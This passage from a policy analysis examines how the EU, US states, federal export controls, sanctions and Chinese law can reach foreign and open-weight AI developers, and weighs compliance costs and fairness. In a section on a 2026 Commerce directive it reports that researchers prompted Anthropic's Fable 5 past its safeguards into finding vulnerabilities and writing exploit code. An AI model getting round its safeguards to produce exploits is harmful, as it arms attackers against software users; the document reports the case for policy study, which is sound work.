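Both companies answered the requests. They have Irish subsidiaries and many paying customers in Europe, so the Commission could collect a fine from them and hurt their business by restricting their models. A laboratory in Hangzhou that sold API access in euros would have some of the same reasons to cooperate, but one that only published weights would have far fewer. The Commission could impose the same fine on it but might find no European bank account or customer to collect from.

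### Clearview AI and DeepSeek

For several years, European privacy regulators have been trying to fine Clearview AI, a New York company that collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service for police. Clearview had no office in Europe and said it had no customers there.

| Country | Fine | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | 2022 |
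| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | 2022 and 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | 2024 |

These fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public evidence that Clearview has paid any of it. The company called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the directors personally responsible, and in October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. People can be easier to reach than companies because they travel. But in Illinois, where Clearview could not avoid being sued, it settled a case in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States.

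The comparison with Clearview slightly understates the chance that foreign developers will comply with the AI Act, because Clearview could not have complied without giving up photographs its product depended on, while most of the Act's duties for model developers involve documents and tests. A foreign laboratory might decide that complying costs less than leaving a fine unpaid. If it refuses, Clearview's experience suggests that a larger fine would make little difference.

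DeepSeek had a very popular app in Europe, so it had something to lose there. On 28 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator asked the company what it did with Italians' personal data. By the next day, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

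New users could no longer install the app in the normal way, although some people reported that the website and existing copies of the app still worked. The order had no effect on the weights of DeepSeek-R1, the model behind the app. Anyone in Italy could still download them from Hugging Face, and Microsoft had added the model to its cloud service the day before the order. A person running the weights at home sends no data to DeepSeek, so the order did not need to cover them to protect users' data. But a safety regulator would be worried about the model itself, so removing the app would not be enough.

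DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which had objected that the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could include made-up information. The authority closed its case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. A Chinese developer will sometimes negotiate with a European regulator, at least when it wants European users and the request is easy to meet.

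### Repositories and cloud companies

If a regulator can't reach the developer, it may turn to the companies that distribute the model. Hugging Face and the largest American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) have offices and bank accounts in the places where the safety laws apply, and they obey court orders. Hugging Face can remove a model in minutes, and the cloud companies can stop running it for customers.

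The state safety laws give regulators little help here, because they put no safety duties on companies that only host models. But the RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. A court could order the Hangzhou laboratory not to supply its model in New York until it registers. The attorney general could then tell Hugging Face that continuing to offer the files would help the laboratory defy the order.

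Hugging Face would have a serious defence under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what other people post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment against a former client over Yelp reviews, along with an order requiring Yelp to delete them. California's Supreme Court threw out the order against Yelp, and the lead opinion relied on Section 230. No court has decided whether model weights count as information protected by that section. The laboratory's American users might also raise a free-speech objection. Federal sanctions would bind hosts more directly, but a state cannot impose them.

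European regulators have a clearer route, through the companies that host a developer's products. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal content must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. Berlin's privacy regulator used this law in June 2025 when it reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving them to decide whether to block it. The Commission could try reporting model weights to their host in the same way if a developer had supplied them in breach of the AI Act, but it would first have to establish the breach.

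Even a cooperative host can remove a model only from its own site. In August 2024, Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from its Hugging Face page, but users put up a copy on the same site that is still easy to find. A government order would make Hugging Face delete such copies too, but many Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, a repository that Alibaba runs in China. People who have already downloaded the files can also share them directly. If an American cloud company drops a model, its customers can rent machines in Singapore or buy their own.

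Pressure on hosts can still stop most ordinary commercial use. A hospital or bank wants a supplier that will sign a contract, provide support and pass an audit. It will not build a product on files from an anonymous mirror if a regulator has declared the model illegal. Losing those customers could also reduce the developer's income, especially if cloud companies share revenue with it. The threat of losing American distribution might give the Hangzhou laboratory a better reason to publish a framework than a $4 million judgment would.

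A determined attacker needs much less. Kimi K2's weights, which number about a trillion, take up about 500 gigabytes when each is compressed to half a byte, so they fit on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. At $2 an hour for each chip, renting the server costs about $384 a day, and the attacker can give the cloud company any description of the job. A small group planning a biological attack does not need customer support or a lawful copy. The safety laws define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Removing a model from the main hosts would hinder such attackers less than other users, even though they are the people most likely to cause harm on that scale deliberately. It might delay them if the hosts acted within hours of release, before many people had copies.

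### What foreign open-weight developers have done so far

Some developers outside the United States have published safety frameworks without any regulator suing them. Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada published theirs in 2024 and early 2025, after making international safety commitments. All three have released open-weight models. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. DeepSeek added a safety assessment to the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* that September, but it covers a single finished model and is not a framework.

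Cohere signed the EU's code of practice, as did several American companies that publish weights for some of their models, including Google, IBM and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Developers that do not sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

| Step | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba |
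|---|---|
| Published frontier safety framework | No public evidence |
| Signature of the EU code of practice | None on the August 2025 list; no public evidence of a later one |
| Authorised representative under the EU AI Act | No public evidence |
| Registration in New York or Illinois | No public evidence; not compulsory until 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports to California | Unknown, because the state keeps them confidential |

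These gaps don't prove that any developer has broken the law. A developer could have an authorised representative without the public knowing, or be exempt from appointing one, and no confirmed figures show that a Chinese open-weight model has exceeded the state laws' compute threshold. New York's public list of registered developers will be the first official record of which foreign companies accept that a state safety law covers them.

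## Export controls, sanctions and China's own rules

Fines have little effect on a developer whose money the authorities cannot reach, but the US federal government can also restrict transactions. Export controls limit what may leave the country or be shared with foreigners, and sanctions limit whom Americans may deal with. China has comparable powers over its own companies and can use them before a Chinese laboratory uploads anything.

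### What counts as an export

The main US controls on products with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover everything in the United States, American products anywhere in the world, and certain foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Whether a covered item needs an export licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

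Emailing a controlled file to Canada is an export, just like shipping goods there. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, known as a "deemed export". A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. If an engineer in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the company has exported them to China. The colleague could take the knowledge home without carrying anything across the border.

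A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read.

Most open-weight models are outside these rules. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. An American laboratory that uploads weights under a permissive licence should easily qualify, but one that sends weights only to approved researchers, who may not pass them on, probably would not.

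The government can narrow this exception. Some encryption software remains subject to export controls even after publication, as do files that let a machine tool produce a gun. BIS could treat the weights of very capable models the same way, although developers would probably object on free-speech grounds.

### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS wrote its first control specifically for model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. This control, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, applied to "certain advanced closed-weight" models. The threshold was 10^26 operations, as in the three state safety laws. According to National Law Review, exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally approve exports to a group of allies and refuse the rest. The law firm Sandler, Travis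 & Rosenberg notes that the rule also covered some weights trained abroad, if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology.

Published weights were exempt, whatever the model's training compute. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, presumably because restricting them would achieve little when foreign rivals could download a better one. Each strong open-weight release would therefore have exempted some closed models.

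A foreign laboratory that trained a closed model on American-designed chips could have needed US permission to send the weights to a partner in another country. Under the exemption, it needed no permission to post the same weights online for everyone, even though nobody could reverse that release.

BIS had still not formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule by mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, though it announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO considered the decision not to enforce it a rule in its own right, of the kind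 that agencies must submit to Congress. In principle, a later administration could start enforcing the Diffusion Rule again.

### The Anthropic directive

With the 2025 rule unenforced, Commerce turned to a quicker tool in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

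On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign person, including its own employees, use one inside or outside the United States. This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS doesn't have to publish such a letter or invite comments first.

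Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days.

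Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

### Is a prompt and a reply an export?

The US Commerce Department treated Anthropic as needing a licence when a user in Toronto asked Fable 5 a question and received an answer, even though the model's weights never left Anthropic's control.

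Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this position novel. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

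The *Harvard Law Review* essay reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the regulations. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, but a Fable 5 user doesn't see the weights, architecture or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

Commerce's best answer is that selling access allows distillation, which gives a rival some of what the weights contain. The essay replies that a skilled engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. That is a good argument about the wording of the regulations, but it doesn't settle the policy problem, because distilling a model may be far more practical than reconstructing a large program and the regulations predate the use of distillation on this scale.

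Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual reply from a model could instead count as controlled technology if it contains information someone needs to make a controlled product. Just Security has also published an argument that frontier models can probably generate controlled technical information. This theory would cover a reply explaining how to build a missile guidance system but not one about tax law, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

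The letter's legal grounds were also an odd match for its scope. One was a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also applied to people such as a Canadian law clerk. The other was a broader power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce would still have had to show that a user's access was an export.

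Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the models and their replies were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide either point.

The withdrawal leaves other companies unsure whether they need a licence. BIS could instead publish a technical threshold, so that developers would know before a release. Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary category that the regulations provide for newly controlled items.

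### Why the same letter would not work on published weights

Anthropic could comply within hours because it controlled every running copy. If it had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, it could not have recalled them on 12 June, and the regulations would not have applied to them because published software is exempt.

The US government can therefore act most forcefully against the developers that keep the most control over their models. Anthropic's tests found that several other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic had an interest in this result. If the result is right, Americans lost access to a closely monitored model for 18 days while a Chinese model with the same abilities in this test stayed available.

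Export controls are also hard to apply to Chinese models, because they restrict what leaves the United States, and a company in Boston that downloads Kimi K3 is importing it.

### What a listing or sanctions would forbid

BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations, and anyone supplying them with certain items needs a licence. For most companies on the list, the requirement covers everything subject to the regulations. BIS can list a company for acting against American security or foreign policy interests, without proving that it broke a law.

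If BIS listed Moonshot, American firms would need an export licence to sell it controlled chips, software or technical data. Foreign resellers of American products would face the same restriction. An American supplier would also need an export licence to send Moonshot a new key for software it already had, because the regulations treat a licence key as an export of the software it unlocks.

Listing a laboratory restricts what Americans send to it, not what they download from it. SiliconANGLE therefore overstates the rule when it describes a listing as effectively banning American companies from using the laboratory's models without a licence. However, an American firm working closely with the laboratory might need a licence to send it unpublished code, and cautious companies might stop using its models altogether.

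BIS listed the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, in January 2025. The company kept publishing weights, and the listing did not prevent Hugging Face from using its GLM 5.2 model in July 2026 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that American frontier models had been little help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours.

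Sanctions go further. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers them, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In their strongest form, they freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to pay it, sell to it or provide it with services. Foreign banks often refuse to deal with such a company too, because they fear losing access to dollars. Moonshot earns money from foreign API customers, so sanctions would probably hurt it much more than a penalty under New York's RAISE Act.

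The act's Berman Amendment bars the president from using it to restrict trade in informational materials, such as books and films. The exception traditionally covers works that already exist, so it fits published model weights better than a hosted service that generates new replies. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. If they do, the Treasury could cut off Moonshot's income but could not stop Americans from downloading its published models.

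| Transaction | If BIS lists the laboratory | If the Treasury fully sanctions it |
|---|---|---|
| A US company sells it controlled chips | Needs a licence | Illegal without permission |
| A US company pays for its API | Generally legal | Illegal without permission |
| A US cloud company shares revenue with it | Generally legal | Illegal without permission |
| An American downloads its published weights | Legal | Uncertain, because of the Berman Amendment |
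| A firm in Singapore runs a copy it already has | Legal | Generally legal |

Commerce can also restrict imports. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit technology from companies under the influence of a foreign adversary, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. The *Harvard Law Review* essay rightly calls the order a poor basis for restricting Anthropic, since the order concerns foreign technology entering the country. For the same reason, it fits a Chinese model rather well. But the order rests on the same emergency powers act, so the question about informational materials would arise again.

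### Distillation and the threats of July 2026

The threats became public in late July, just before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Lawfare also mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

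On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Their advisory did not itself restrict anyone. American developers' terms of service forbid customers to build rival models in this way, but breaking those terms does not in itself break export law. If sending replies to a foreign customer is not an export, export law did not protect what the Chinese companies allegedly took. That may explain the interest in the Entity List, since adding a company to it does not require an illegal export.

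It is also uncertain how much distillation contributed. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think it could explain Kimi K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it is becoming less important. If they are right, blocking distillation would slow Chinese laboratories less than the administration hopes.

### Chokepoints and bans

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". One possible chokepoint under existing law is before an American developer uploads a model. Its weights are not yet published, so BIS could try to intervene with a letter like Anthropic's. Another is the supply of advanced chips, which training requires in large numbers. Chips are physical goods, so customs officers can stop them. An article in Just Security argues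 that controls on chip-making equipment still impose costs and delays, but that controls cannot determine who leads in AI when open-weight developers are spread across the world.

Chip controls could slow the training of new models, but they may also encourage developers to release the weights of the models they finish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model. If a start-up publishes the weights, other companies can supply the computing power to run the model, and the start-up still gets the attention of investors and engineers.

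Another article in Just Security warns that tighter controls on American open weights would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would effectively end open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse by people inside the United States.

Some writers have considered banning dangerous open-weight models outright. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. An article in Tech Policy Press compares a ban to gun control and argues that the government could enforce it through Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies. Enforcement through these companies would probably end most commercial use of the banned models in the United States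 but not stop a determined attacker.

Using those companies creates the sovereignty problem. If Washington ordered Hugging Face to delete a model, a hospital in Nairobi would also lose its usual source for that model. Similarly, Fable 5's users abroad lost access to a product they were paying for in June because of a letter about American national security. To avoid this, a foreign government might encourage its own companies to keep copies of open weights at home.

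### What Chinese law covers

China regulated generative AI early, but its main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI issued in July 2023, apply only to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Providers must prevent prohibited content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

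Moonshot has duties under these measures when it runs its Kimi chatbot for people in Shanghai, but uploading weights for developers in Berlin falls outside them. If another Chinese company builds a public chatbot on those weights, that company becomes responsible for the service. Many of China's duties therefore fall on the company running the service, which Chinese officials can normally find. They can also have a foreign service that breaks the rules blocked at the network level, a power with no equivalent in New York.

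Later Chinese guidance covers open models in more detail. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it and that criminals can adapt such models for their own use. The framework is advisory and does not require developers to get permission before publishing a model.

### Will Beijing restrict open weights?

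By July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. In the *South China Morning Post*, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thought China might decide that models approaching Mythos's abilities were too dangerous to release openly. Uren expects the same and cites a British government estimate that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier.

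Later that month, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers concluded that China had decided in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, noting that Xi also called for security and "controllability", and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. The 2023 measures also pair development with security. Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent would cause a crackdown, because the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to cause one.

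Beijing could build on existing export rules. In 2020 it added certain AI technologies to its list of restricted technology exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Those rules mainly cover commercial transfers and may not apply to a free upload. But Webster has little doubt that the government could stop a release, "whether through legal or other means", and a private instruction to Moonshot's managers might be enough.

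China also has reasons to let the releases continue. The releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and compete with the expensive closed models of American companies. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that being open was necessary "for people to use our models".

### Control by the developer's own country

A developer's home government is in the best position to prevent a dangerous release. It can inspect the laboratory, question the staff and stop an upload, and its courts will enforce its orders. The Anthropic case shows how quickly such intervention can work, even on doubtful legal grounds. If a Chinese open-weight model were dangerous enough to concern regulators in New York or Brussels, an order from Beijing would achieve more than any fine those regulators could impose.

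But neither of them can make Beijing give the order. Chinese officials will consider the risks to China first, and they may accept risks to other countries in return for influence or revenue. Their interests partly overlap with those of other governments. Xi's speech also called for better safeguards against losing control of AI, and an open model that helps criminals attack banks could also be used against Chinese banks.

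Home-country control is also much less useful for disclosure. If Beijing privately approved a release after its own tests, a hospital in Buffalo would learn nothing about the model's risks. The state laws and the EU AI Act would still be needed to require disclosure, and China's secrecy rules might prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing what those laws require. New limits in China also wouldn't affect earlier releases such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, or stop developers in other countries from publishing their own models.

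## The dispute over innovation, compliance costs and fairness

The laws now in force mostly require documents, tests and reports. Critics first raised many of their objections against harsher bills, such as California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act. Legislators have since dropped or softened many of the provisions that open-source groups and companies attacked, but critics still repeat the old objections, some of which still apply.

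### Open source and the original RAISE Act

The AI Alliance campaigned against the RAISE Act in the second half of 2025, while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. IBM and Meta launched the group in 2023, and it has more than 190 member companies, universities and non-profits. It mainly argued that developers who publish their models' weights cannot predict or prevent everything strangers do with them, yet the bill forbade releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass harm. The Alliance expected developers to stop publishing weights, which would leave New York's start-ups with a few proprietary models to choose from.

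IBM and Meta also opposed the bill directly, calling it unworkable for small developers, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Both companies publish open-weight models, so they were also defending their own releases. Assemblyman Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million on training frontier models. Bores described the text correctly. The Alliance told readers that the act would regulate developers who spent more than $5 million, but that was only the threshold for counting a distilled model as a frontier model.

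The March 2026 amendment dealt with some of the Alliance's objections and not others.

| Objection to the original act | Position after the amendment |
|---|---|
| Developers must not release a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" | Gone; large developers follow a framework they write themselves |
| Distilled models count if they cost more than $5 million | Gone |
| Penalties reach $10 million, then $30 million | Cut to $1 million and $3 million |
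| Developers cannot report what other people do with their models | Partly survives; they must report critical incidents they learn of |
| Company laboratories get no exemption for research or internal use | Survives, and large developers must now summarise the risks of internal use |
| The compute test ignores what a model can do | Survives |
| Foreign developers are out of scope | Never accurate, though many foreign models fall below the threshold |

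The reporting problem is less serious than it seems. As Eden notes, Hochul accepted in her signing memo that developers "may describe limitations on their knowledge" of incidents involving models that others have modified. The memo is not part of the statute, but it would be hard to punish a developer that reported what it knew and was open about the gaps.

The thresholds are the better answer to the general charge. A volunteer project or start-up below the states' compute threshold has no duties under these laws, and SB 53's findings show that legislators meant to spare such developers. Critics can fairly object that a compute threshold doesn't measure danger. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that too broad a definition puts needless rules on relatively benign models. That could happen under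 the state laws as more models pass 10^26 operations, but the smaller developers of those models would only have to make light disclosures.

Developers might also hold back because they misunderstand the law. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. It found that members saw regulation as discouraging openness, and gave SB 1047's "kill switch" as an example. Fear of that vetoed bill could still affect what people publish, but it is a poor argument for changing SB 53, which does not require a kill switch.

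One real deterrent to publishing weights remains. A large developer that plans to do so has to describe in its framework how it handles catastrophic risk. If someone later strips out the safeguards and causes a disaster, victims suing under ordinary negligence law could use those documents to argue that the developer knew the danger. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer hosted access. Developers of hosted models create the same kind of record, but they can act on it after release.

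There is little evidence either way about how developers have responded to these laws. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that in August 2026, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Meta planned to publish the weights of a new version of its Muse Spark model. Meta's revenue would put it in the upper tier if the model passed the compute threshold. One planned release can't show that the law deters nobody, but the critics have not identified a model that a developer withheld because of these laws.

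### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published a detailed estimate, in hours or money, of what a large developer spends to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois audit or the EU's code of practice. The figures critics usually quote are for a different part of the EU AI Act.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act: up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, and up to 17% of a system's total cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites both figures to explain why companies might look for ways around the Act. Neither figure covers the duties on frontier models. The 17% comes from 2021 research for the European Commission on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The researchers assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000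 a year, or 17% of that amount. They treated this as an upper limit for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements.

The 17% figure makes no sense for a frontier model. Most of the €29,000 was for staff time spent on documents, testing and record-keeping, and that work does not take a thousand times longer when the training run costs a thousand times more. Renting the computers for a training run of 10^26 operations costs around $140 million, so applying the 17% would put compliance at $24 million.

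The €400,000 figure works better as a rough comparison because it is a sum rather than a percentage. At $1.15 to the euro it comes to $460,000. For a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, the share of revenue is:

$460,000 ÷ $500,000,000 ≈ 0.09%

A frontier developer would probably spend more, since testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons takes specialists. In a hypothetical case, ten full-time employees at $400,000 each and an Illinois auditor at $1 million would cost $5 million. That is 1% of the smallest qualifying revenue, $500 million, and 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion. The laws add less than the full cost of this work, because most leading American laboratories already tested their models and published frameworks before any state required it.

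Low compliance costs help to explain why some large developers support the rules. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed disclosure requirements for only the largest developers, two months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Anthropic already had its own safety framework, so a law requiring one would cost it little and might cost a less prepared rival more.

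Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a standard designed around the most resource-heavy models still affects everyone who builds on them. The most likely effect on start-ups is higher prices, and a cost of 1% of a supplier's revenue should raise its prices by about 1% at most. Losing access to a model would hurt them more, for example if its developer withheld it from New York. But a developer with $500 million in revenue would be giving up a very large market to avoid writing some documents.

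### A non-profit or university above the line

Compliance costs that are trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue can be serious for a research group. The states' lower tier imposes light duties, which largely solves this problem for independent non-profits.

Universities could fare worse because the revenue test refers to gross revenue and does not mention profit or the source of the money. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants, investments and health care. If all of that counts, Stanford would become a large frontier developer the day it began training a frontier model, with heavier duties than a start-up that earned $400 million from selling one. New York's research exemption would cover Columbia, but the University of Chicago would need a yearly audit under Illinois law from 2028. Few universities can afford $140 million for a training run, so this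 drafting fault is not yet a burden, but cheaper chips or a donated supercomputer could make it one.

A small developer is more likely to have trouble in the EU. The EU's safety duties begin at 10^25 operations, a training run costing perhaps $14 million, regardless of the developer's revenue. A non-profit with a budget of $30 million could reach that level. If the safety work cost it $460,000, that would be 1.5% of its budget, about seventeen times the share for a company with $500 million. The non-profit could argue that giving a model away is not a commercial activity, but it would risk a large fine if the Commission disagreed.

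### Fifty laws or one template

Opponents of state regulation fear that developers will have to follow a different law in every state. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a federal statute to displace the state laws. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Comments on AI Action Plan* points to privacy law, where it says differing state laws have cost the American economy up to $112 billion a year.

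That number matches a 2022 projection by the think tank ITIF of what companies might pay if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws, so it was a forecast rather than a measured cost. Privacy laws also apply to a huge number of ordinary businesses, while the three AI safety laws apply to a few developers and are nearly identical in their definitions, thresholds and main duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard.

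The remaining differences are mostly additional requirements. Illinois requires the audit and an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors. A developer can set up the Illinois system once and use it everywhere. It still has to deal with three agencies, which will matter more if they interpret the same words differently.

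All three legislatures also planned for federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that files a declaration that it will follow the designated standard can then comply with state law by doing so. If it violates the federal standard, it also violates state law.

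California and New York accept federal compliance only for critical incident reports. Illinois also accepts it for frameworks and audits, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. Even a good federal standard would therefore leave developers maintaining two state frameworks, unless Congress preempted them. State agencies also decide whether a federal rule qualifies, so a state that disliked the federal approach could decline to recognise it.

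Views on the fragmentation argument no longer follow political lines neatly. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours light regulation, but in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, put the RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, complaining of "mountains of paperwork". Bailey has the better case on these three laws, because the developer writes most of the paperwork's content and much of it already existed.

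OpenAI draws a different conclusion from the similarity of the three laws. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* treats them as a consensus that Congress should adopt, a process the company calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI would gain from this, since it already has to meet the state duties and a single federal law could protect it from stricter state laws later. More states may legislate in the meantime, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A fourth state law would add little compliance work if it copied the existing ones, but a different threshold or incident-reporting deadline would greatly strengthen the argument that state laws form a patchwork.

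### Domestic developers comply and foreign rivals do not

Eden, who advises businesses ranging from new companies to very large ones at the law firm BurgherGray, makes the clearest complaint about fairness. New York's attorney general has no practical way to make a Chinese developer without an American presence comply, so the RAISE Act may burden domestic companies while leaving foreign competitors "effectively untouched". Eden thinks this could make the act "a competitive drag on U.S. AI development" more than a safety measure.

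Eden is right that New York would struggle to collect a penalty in China, but that doesn't mean American companies are at a serious disadvantage. He gives no estimate of the cost of compliance, and he dismisses a $1 million penalty as a rounding error for the largest developers. Compliance costs of a similar size would also be negligible for them. Customers choosing between an American API and a free Chinese model face differences in price and ability much larger than 1%.

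Many of the foreign rivals may also have no obligations under the state laws, because the Chinese open-weight models with published training figures fall well below the states' compute threshold. This gives these models an advantage over larger American ones. Removing it would require a different threshold, since even perfect enforcement would not affect models below the current one.

A foreign developer above the threshold that ignores the law and sells hosted access to businesses may lose a contract for lacking a safety framework long before a regulator acts. A developer that only publishes weights has less to lose. But it earns nothing from downloads, so the money it saves on compliance doesn't directly help it take paying customers from an American rival. American cloud companies might take those customers instead by hosting the model.

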